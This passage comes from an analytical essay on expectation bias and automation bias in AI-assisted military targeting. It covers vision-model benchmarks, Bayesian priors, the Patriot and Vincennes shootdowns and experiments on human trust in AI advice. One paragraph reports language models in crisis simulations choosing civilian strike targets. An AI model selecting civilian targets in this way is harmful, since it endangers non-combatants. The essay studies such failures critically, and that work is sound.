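None of this is an error if the prior is right. Scenario fulfilment, however, counts the prior twice, and software can do the same. Suppose an image model receives a 75 per cent prior that a site is military and a picture too blurred to add any information. The model outputs the prior unchanged, as 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. If a data-fusion platform treats this output as new evidence, it multiplies those odds by its own prior odds of 3 to 1 and gets 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The probability has risen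 by 15 points without any new information about the site.

### Priors and thresholds that people set

Someone has to choose both the prior and how certain the software must be before it nominates a target. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a commander considers a strike on an airliner nine times as bad as a missed attacker, the threshold is 90 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of striking an airliner is then as bad as a 90 per cent chance of missing an attacker. In the example above, a flagged aircraft just reaches this threshold with a 50 per cent prior and falls far short with a 5 per cent prior.

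The sensor also has a threshold. A stricter setting might flag 70 per cent of hostile aircraft and only 2 per cent of civilian ones, which raises the likelihood ratio of a flag from 9 to 35. With a 5 per cent prior, the probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile rises from 32 to 65 per cent, but the sensor misses 30 per cent of attackers instead of 10. Whoever picks the setting decides whether to risk more missed attackers or more false alarms, perhaps months before any aircraft appears.

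Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured how much the strength of a prior matters in eleven vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words. They used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured each model's prior by asking for an answer without the picture, and kept only the cases in which the model favoured the expected answer. When shown the clear picture, the models gave the answer it supported in 64 to 82 per cent of these cases. In most of the others, they gave the expected answer, such as the parrot.

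The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise. The models were more likely to follow the picture over the prior when the picture was clearer and when the prior was weaker, and the two effects added together on a log-odds scale. Bayes' rule has the same form, since taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition. Relying more on the prior when a picture is blurred is also consistent with the rule. The models' answers about the clear pictures are harder to defend.

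The effect was consistent but small. Clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in which pictures prevailed over the prior, so an operator who knew both would still be poor at predicting which unexpected object a model will misreport. The experiment also tested a prior the model had learned, not a number set by an officer, so it shows that prior strength affects the answer but not how much a given military setting would change it.

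### Training images that tie objects to their surroundings

A classifier may learn an object's surroundings along with the object. If most of the rocket launchers in its training pictures are on military bases, it can learn to use fences and bunkers as evidence of a launcher. This is useful on an ordinary base but dangerous when a civilian object is in a place that looks military.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this kind of shortcut with pictures of familiar things they had slightly changed, such as a five-legged puma or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. On the changed ones, their average accuracy was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of their answers would have been right for the normal version. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38 per cent,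 so the background had evidently been biasing the models towards the usual answer.

One of their tests needed no knowledge of the world. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, changed a single cell and asked the models to count the marks in it. The models were right 22 per cent of the time, and 43 per cent of their answers matched the number that the neighbouring cells implied. This is probably the closest of these tests to a targeting problem, because an analyst may need to know whether one building in a row of barracks is something else.

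Newer models do better but have the same weakness. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. The majority answer of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, was correct for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. In 77 per cent of their mistakes, the models gave the normal count. Poor counting alone would have spread the mistakes over many numbers.

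The models wrongly gave the normal count 64 to 67 per cent of the time when the researchers removed a part, but 22 to 36 per cent of the time when they added one. A military classifier with a similar tendency could report a launcher on a truck that usually carries one but has none.

In both experiments, the visual information seems to have reached the software. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it judged the leg-counting pictures correctly 95 per cent of the time. The failure came later, when the model turned what it had encoded into an answer, so a better camera would not fix it. Vankadaru and DuTell found that sharpening the unexpected object did not help either, and that strengthening the internal components that carry the picture's evidence recovered only 12 to 33 per cent of the overridden pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually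 There*, a 2026 benchmark, likewise found that models given extra views of the visual evidence may fail to use it when it conflicts with what they learned.

These tests used animals and logos, altered to defeat expectation, and their error rates don't carry over to drone video. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most runs. A change of landscape is a more direct military worry. The policy group ARI warned in April 2026 that a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do worse on Russia or Germany, and that a targeting model moved to a new theatre can give confident but wrong answers. ARI gives no measured rates for this, but it is plausible that the same mechanism is at work, with the software applying the regularities of one place to another.

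### Old records treated as current

A database label is also a prior, and often a very strong one, because software tends to display it as a fact, without a probability. Sharkey's example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database, and dives on the radar if the database does not list it as friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. It has no emotions, but it does not weigh any evidence that could contradict the database.

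An example with invented numbers shows how much the age of a record can matter. Suppose that analysts are 99 per cent sure a building is military when they list it, and that each year 5 per cent of such buildings pass into civilian use and stay there. After ten years, the prior should be about 59 per cent. A new picture then suggests civilian use. It is nine times as likely if the building is civilian as if it is military (a likelihood ratio of 1/9, the same as for the sensor's failure to flag an aircraft). Applying Bayes' rule correctly to this picture, software that still uses the 99 per cent prior calculates a 92 per cent probability that the building is military, while software that adjusts for the record's age calculates 14 per cent.

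The closest measurement of how a label affects a vision model is fairly reassuring. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped shoe, accuracy dropped by a further 2 to 6 points. Alzahrani and colleagues did the reverse, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question, and found almost no change because the models had already recognised the parrot from the picture.

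A stale record probably does more damage when software passes it on without any model analyzing an image. Press accounts of the 2026 strike on the school in Minab mention an outdated entry. An identifier can also go stale within minutes. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that the Aegis system on the Vincennes reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant fighter. An operator who was asked about the old number then correctly answered that it was a fighter and was descending. Fogarty's investigation explained the reported descent differently, so their account is disputed. If Jatho and Kroll are right, the report of a descent came from an outdated label and not from anyone's expectation of an attack.

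### The wording of a prompt

Language models add a source of expectation-driven error that older targeting software did not have, because an officer can put an assumption into the question without noticing. For example, "Which of these buildings stores missiles?" presupposes that one of them does. *Confirming Our Biases?*, a 2026 paper on this problem, defines confirmation bias in a language model as a tendency to go along with the assumptions and framing of the prompt, which doesn't require the model to believe anything.

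Wording measurably affects what models report from pictures. Vankadaru and DuTell added a phrase to the question that made the expected answer more or less likely, and the answers of the three models they tested this way moved in the predicted direction. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to reduce the error by telling models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they actually saw. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent. An instruction to look carefully is easy to add and helps slightly, but it is too weak to serve as a safeguard.

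Models can also go wrong when they choose what evidence to look for. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a psychological experiment from 1960 in which a person sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to discover the hidden rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 is told that it fits the rule, but learns little. Testing 1, 2, 3 would reveal that the real rule is "increasing numbers". A targeting assistant deciding which database to search next has a similar choice between looking for more signs of missiles at the warehouse and looking for signs of a bakery.

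All eleven model set-ups in the experiment mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made about two tests that could have disproved its guess for every three that agreed with it, and one smaller model made about one for every seven. Switching on step-by-step reasoning helped the models find more rules but did not make them more likely to try to disprove their guesses. Advice that psychologists had developed for people, such as proposing a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, did help. With this advice, the average success rate among the six set-ups with reasoning switched on rose from 42 to 56 per cent.

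A known weakness of the experiment is that testing a case that fits the current guess is sometimes the right choice, because it can show that the guess is too broad. The models tested were also well behind those of late 2026. Still, the result suggests that a system without emotions can search in a one-sided way, and that its instructions can reduce this.

In simulated targeting, the number of civilian strikes varied widely between models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 crisis simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for states in conflict. All three models chose some civilian targets, with violation rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models chose civilian objects from a list of actions rather than mistaking them for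 military ones, so the results can't show how expectation affects identification. They do show that replacing one model with another may change a command's tolerance for civilian harm without anyone having decided to change it.

### How reliable machine vision is now

Experiments designed to violate expectations can make machine vision look worse than it usually is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of which include a picture. The five best of 18 current models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly. On this evidence, it is no longer reasonable to say that machines see too poorly to compete with a person on simple tasks.

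The researchers measured reliability by writing each question in four closely related versions and estimating how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent. On purely visual questions, the best model scored 90 per cent and the weakest of the top nine scored 62 per cent. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers, most often because the model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, which is a problem when looking for vehicles under trees.

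Only 8 per cent of the wrong answers were clearly expectation-driven, meaning that the model ignored a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. That is far below the 77 per cent in *CounterCount*, where the visible evidence in every altered picture contradicted expectation. The true share is probably higher than 8 per cent, since a miscount of legs caused by an expectation of four could be recorded as a plain miscount. Even so, ordinary perceptual mistakes seem to be the larger problem for current models on everyday pictures. In war, unusual cases may be more common than in either test, because armies disguise their equipment and civilians move into abandoned buildings.

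Different models also tend to make the same errors. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. Shared errors matter for Arkin's hope that machines will combine many sources. If two independent sensors of the kind described above both flag an aircraft, the likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 = 81, and a 5 per cent prior rises to 81 per cent. If the second sensor makes the same mistakes as the first, its flag adds no information, and the correct probability is still 32 per cent. Software that assumes independence will report 81 per cent in both cases. Jatho and Kroll add that each extra sensor gives an enemy another input to deceive, and they consider it an open question whether combining sensors makes a system harder to deceive.

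### What survives of Arkin's argument

Arkin was right that a machine doesn't panic. His point about self-preservation also holds, but it depends on the vehicle being unmanned rather than on the software. An empty boat can wait for a better look at an approaching aircraft because its owners can accept losing it. If the same software had been defending the Vincennes, a missed attack would have killed sailors, and the software's designers would have had to account for that when setting the threshold for firing.

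There is less support for the idea that a machine can weigh contradicting data without haste. In air defence, the attacker's speed sets the deadline whether a person or a machine is deciding. More time to reason also helps models little with pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but 3 on visual ones. Alzahrani and colleagues measured a gain of 3.8 points on their altered pictures.

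The machine's best advantage, which Arkin did not stress, is that people can inspect and change its priors, at least when someone has written them down. After the Vincennes incident, General Crist had to order a correction to a standing order and rely on crews to absorb it. An engineer can change a prior in the software and replay a thousand recorded encounters to see which decisions change, whereas nobody can rerun a human crew through the same seven minutes with a weaker expectation of attack. The experiments on altered pictures perform roughly this kind of rerun on models, so the evidence about machine expectation is in some ways better than the evidence about people.

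Learned expectations are harder to trace than programmed ones. ARI notes that engineers can trace why older systems such as Aegis and Patriot produced a given output because those systems follow explicit rules, whereas a trained network has no line of code stating that launchers are found on bases. Testers can discover such a pattern only if they think to try pictures that violate it.

A machine doesn't tire, so its attention won't drift in the eighth hour of watching a car in Kabul, but it can still be inconsistent. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others.

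Arkin's claim that machines need not be prone to scenario fulfilment is defensible as a claim about design. A machine can avoid it if its builders choose sensible priors, keep them separate from the sensor evidence, give records less weight as they age, and test the system on cases that contradict what it learned. This effort is worth more than the same effort spent on one crew because it improves every copy of the software, though any mistake the builders leave in will also be in every copy.

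## Why people over-rely on automated advice

Targeting software with well-chosen priors will still make mistakes, and armed forces mostly rely on a person to catch them. That person can catch a mistake only by comparing the software's output with something else, such as the original image. People tend to make this comparison less often as they see the software get more decisions right.

Suppose an analyst checks a classifier's first fifty labels against the original images and finds that all fifty are right. Each check takes a few minutes and a queue is building up, so she starts to open only the images that seem odd. Later she approves most labels straight from the list and turns her attention to work where it seems to make more difference. When the classifier then labels a bakery as a missile store, she doesn't find out, because only the check she skipped would have revealed the error.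 As far as she knows, the software has never been wrong, so she has even less reason to check.

### The first experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of this over-reliance in 1999, using 80 students and a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. These events happened 100 times over eight flights. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never would.

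Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Commission errors were even more common than these omission errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly half followed five or six.

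Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) held that the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. Skitka's averages make it possible to work out where each group went wrong:

| Average errors per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| On the 88 events where the aid was right | 4.97 | 16.15 |
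| On the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 6.36 | 0.17 |
| On all 100 events | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six. Skitka scored the six unannounced events leniently, counting any button press as noticing, which probably helps explain why unaided students did so well on them. On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if an error on the events it gets wrong is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on the others. In a cockpit or a targeting cell, the ratio could easily be higher, since designers automate routine cases first and the unusual ones may be the most dangerous.

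The students underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and they were just as pessimistic about its instructions. Most of them often didn't check the gauge, even though believing that nearly one instruction in five was wrong gave them good reason to.

### Attention, responsibility and effort

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the most influential explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention,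 while the automated aid seemed to be handling the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and practice did not remove them.

This theory also covers errors people make after looking at the relevant information. In experiments on commission errors, some people didn't complete the cross-check, others saw the contradicting information and discounted it, and a few looked directly at it without taking it in. Laziness doesn't easily explain the last error, because those people had already made the effort to look.

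The evidence on workload is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines with software that sometimes missed errors or gave false alerts. Participants made both omission and commission errors, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions increased these errors. If competing demands for attention fully explained over-reliance, both should have increased them.

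People may also over-rely on automated advice because they treat the machine as a colleague who has taken over part of the job. People put in less effort when they share a task, and Skitka found some signs of this. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more wrong instructions they followed (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the questionnaire after flying, so it isn't clear that the attitude came first. In a follow-up with 144 students, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, whether they worked alone or in pairs.

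The main rival to all of these explanations denies that little checking has to be a bias at all. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that someone who divides their attention among many instruments in the best possible way will still miss some failures. To call that person complacent, a researcher has to show that they looked less often than the best schedule requires. A simple version of the rule is that a check is worthwhile when

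chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

If software is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a six-minute check catches half of the mistakes, an analyst would need on average 400 checks, or 40 hours of work, to find one mistake. That is too long to spend on an error in a warehouse inventory, but not on preventing a strike on a family home. The analyst, however, does all the work and sees 399 checks change nothing, while other people would suffer the harm from a missed mistake. Skipping checks can therefore be reasonable from the analyst's point of view and still be far too risky for the people near the target.

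Skitka's experiment can't fully separate this account from the others. Checking a gauge took the students very little effort, which counts against this account, but they also faced no penalty for mistakes. The distinction matters in practice because an analyst who sensibly skips checks to save effort should respond to higher stakes or easier checks, while one who looks at the information without taking it in may not.

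### Aids for military decisions

In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, extended this concern to military decisions made under time pressure. Tests of a decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight had already shown the potential for automation bias, and a higher level of automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

What the software automates also seems to matter. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target in a simulated command post. Some versions of the software only organised information, while others recommended a decision. Both kinds made people faster when they worked correctly. When the more reliable software made a mistake, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised information. This is plausible because a person reading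 organised information still has to compare the options and may notice that something doesn't fit. With less reliable software, both kinds reduced accuracy when they failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a rifle-mounted aid that queries a soldier's target and reports either "friend" or "unknown". As with an aircraft's transponder, "unknown" is only weak evidence of an enemy. Participants relied on "unknown" more appropriately when the researchers had told them how reliable the aid was, so at least part of the problem was that they could not work out its reliability from experience.

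### More reliable software, fewer caught mistakes

Lyell and Coiera's review of research on automation bias found that people make more bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In an early experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants caught 82 per cent of failures when the system's reliability kept changing and 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Users keep checking a system that visibly gets worse from time to time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in medicine, where users are least likely to catch errors if the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks and their shift is ending. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. In targeting, the equivalent would be a display that shows no sign of civilians.

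As AI improves, then, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes. This does not mean that more mistakes will get through, because there will also be fewer to catch. The number that nobody notices is

recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones the reviewer misses

The figures below are invented, but they show how these can move in different directions.

| | Recommendations | Wrong | Share missed by reviewer | Unnoticed mistakes |
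|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Newer software | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Newer software, more targets | 5,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

With the same workload, the newer software is clearly safer. Even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only ten mistakes, compared with the 30 that got past review with the older software. But the reviewer now stops two mistakes instead of 70, so an armed force that measured the value of human review on the older software would greatly overestimate its value on the newer one. And if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets, the number of unnoticed mistakes can rise above the original 30, even though each recommendation is more likely to be correct.

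Real systems can also reduce total errors. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Research on automation bias does not show that people generally do better without automated help.

Most of these experiments used simple aids that followed fixed rules, so their findings may not apply to current AI. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of people working with AI and confirmed the basic effect, but thought that excessive trust and limited attention were too simple an explanation. They also pointed to the difficulty of verifying the output and to the user's expertise and knowledge of AI. The difficulty of verification may well matter most in targeting. Skitka's students could check a gauge in a second, but an analyst who doubts a fused assessment may have to go back through intercepts and images from several agencies.

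Studies of doctors suggest that language models have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a current model gave them wrong diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) discusses a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A commander therefore can't use an analyst's confidence as evidence that the analyst has checked the AI's advice.

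*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong when cases are ambiguous or rare, when time is short, and when the interface encourages people to accept advice by default. These conditions are all common in targeting.

People sometimes trust machines too little. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) contrasts automation bias with a "trust gap", its name for algorithm aversion. It cites experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human when both made mistakes. Trust seems to grow slowly with success and can disappear after one visible failure. The paper also describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American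 missile launches with its highest level of confidence. Petrov thought there was an even chance that the attack was real, but he correctly reported a malfunction.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army went through both stages with Patriot, its air and missile defence system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system over more than 35 years, traces the trouble in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Patriot's automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and the software is more likely to misclassify one.

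When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the engagement. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army took the war as proof that the system worked. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this was dangerous, but his warning had no effect. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

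The first shootdown came on 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq. Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Patriot missile killed both men on the Tornado. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem or included it in operator training. Two days after the shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it without hurting anyone.

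After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a battery could fire. About a week later, a display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars that follow the same aircraft from nearby positions can interfere with each other and create these "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Because there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

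Horowitz and colleagues write that people kept the final decision to fire in both shootdowns. Hawley's more detailed account of the second, that of the F/A-18, is hard to reconcile with this, because the director didn't know or had forgotten that his order would launch a missile. The Tornado shootdown fits the definition of a commission error fairly well, since the crew acted on a wrong classification. The F/A-18 shootdown also began with a false track, but the fatal step was misunderstanding what the software would do. The second look failed because it depended on someone knowing which mode the batteries were in.

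The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that a series of human and technical failures had coincided, and criticised the system's displays, software and operating philosophy as unsuited to the mission. Patriot's friend-or-foe identification had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and the board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that stressed "rote drills" over judgement. Army researchers called the crews' trust "unwarranted and uncritical" and described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

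An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He thought the basic mistake was expecting people to watch a reliable machine for long periods and then step in at once. A general described the job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules call for human control.

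*Machine Failing* doubts that better crews would have changed much, because the faulty identification equipment left them little time or information to overrule the system. This is a serious objection to calling the shootdowns automation bias, because a crew with a minute to act and no independent source of information can check very little anyway. It was mainly the Army that over-relied on the system. It had years to act on its test results and on Hawley's paper, and it chose the default mode and the length of the training.

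After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so this nearly removed Patriot from the war, but Iraq fired no more of them. Within about two weeks, American forces had gone from trusting the system without question to hardly using it. The Army later taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

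### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show that an organisation's rules and training can encourage or discourage automation bias, even when the technology is similar.

The Navy tends to favour human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty. Army crews in 2003, by contrast, had learned to react quickly and trust the machine.

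However, the Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew shot down an airliner that the system was correctly tracking as it climbed. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that sceptical users can also fail, especially under stress. Distrusting a machine is not the same as being cautious. The manual instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct friend-or-foe reply arrives, so a crew that follows it can doubt the equipment and still fire.

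A sceptical culture doesn't reliably prevent automation bias either. In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the crew of the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, assumed that their friend-or-foe system was working when it wasn't. The Navy had warned sailors about that fault more than thirty years earlier.

These cases are not enough to establish which service's approach is safer. Each service has only a handful of known shootdowns, and nobody has published how many correct decisions crews made under each approach. The two systems also do different jobs. Patriot was defending against ballistic missiles, for which a slow human decision can be as bad as none, while the Vincennes had to identify a single aircraft flying no faster than an airliner. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where operators who trust the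 machine too little could be overwhelmed.

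## What experiments with soldiers and lethal choices found

Accident reports show that people can trust a targeting machine too much or wrongly doubt it, but not how often they make either mistake. Researchers have tried to measure this in five experiments by asking soldiers, cadets or members of the public to make simulated military decisions with advice from AI. The results seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, civilians reversed most of their decisions when a robot randomly disagreed with them, while in another, military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted a human officer.

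### Advice that nobody could check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the heaviest reliance on AI advice. They asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to imagine operating an armed drone. Participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

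The robot disagreed at random in half the trials, so its advice was right about half the time and contained no information. Participants didn't know this, and the researchers never told them which answers had been correct. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
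| Reversed the decision on the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates cover all disagreements, including those in which the participant was wrong and the robot happened to be right. Participants changed their answers more often in those cases, but the fall in accuracy shows that they also abandoned many correct answers. They were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop a strike than to start one.

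The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine displayed its disagreement in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to targeting, because military software communicates mostly through text and symbols.

Given what the participants believed, changing their answers was fairly sensible. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose someone is right 65 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the odds that the person is right are 65/35 × 20/80, or about 0.46, a probability of 32 per cent, so that person should switch. The participants' mistake was to rate the robot so highly when it had introduced itself as fallible and had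 no track record.

In the laboratory, participants who deferred to the AI were no more confident afterwards than before, at about 48 out of 100. They still doubted the answer, but a commander who saw only the final decision could not know this.

Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to convey grave stakes, not to resemble military identification. It probably differs most from real targeting in that participants could not look at the symbol again. An analyst who doubts a classifier can usually reopen the image, but an air-defence crew with a minute to decide may be in much the same position as these participants.

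### Advice that people could check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people something to compare the advice with. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then identified ten more aircraft. They had either seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

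After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was wrong about half the time regardless of how they described its source.

Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice. This figure has to be converted to a share of disagreements before it can be compared with Holbrook and colleagues' result. When there are only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will disagree with the first answer about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements. That is lower than the 58 to 67 per cent who gave way to the robot, but the gap is smaller than the one between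 the raw figures.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. The predicted chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too readily, and people with more knowledge know better when to doubt it.

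The evidence for the top of this curve is thin. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to about 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The 16 per cent figure therefore describes people who were rare in the sample. Switching less is also not necessarily better, since half of the advice was right. A more useful result is that, among people who did badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

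Many participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would produce 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by taking advice that is also right half the time, so it is not clear that these people relied on the advice too much. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for the junior personnel who would actually identify aircraft, but their next experiment gave reasons to doubt this.

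### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52 per cent right.

The cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing, whereas the civilians changed about 11.5 per cent either way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

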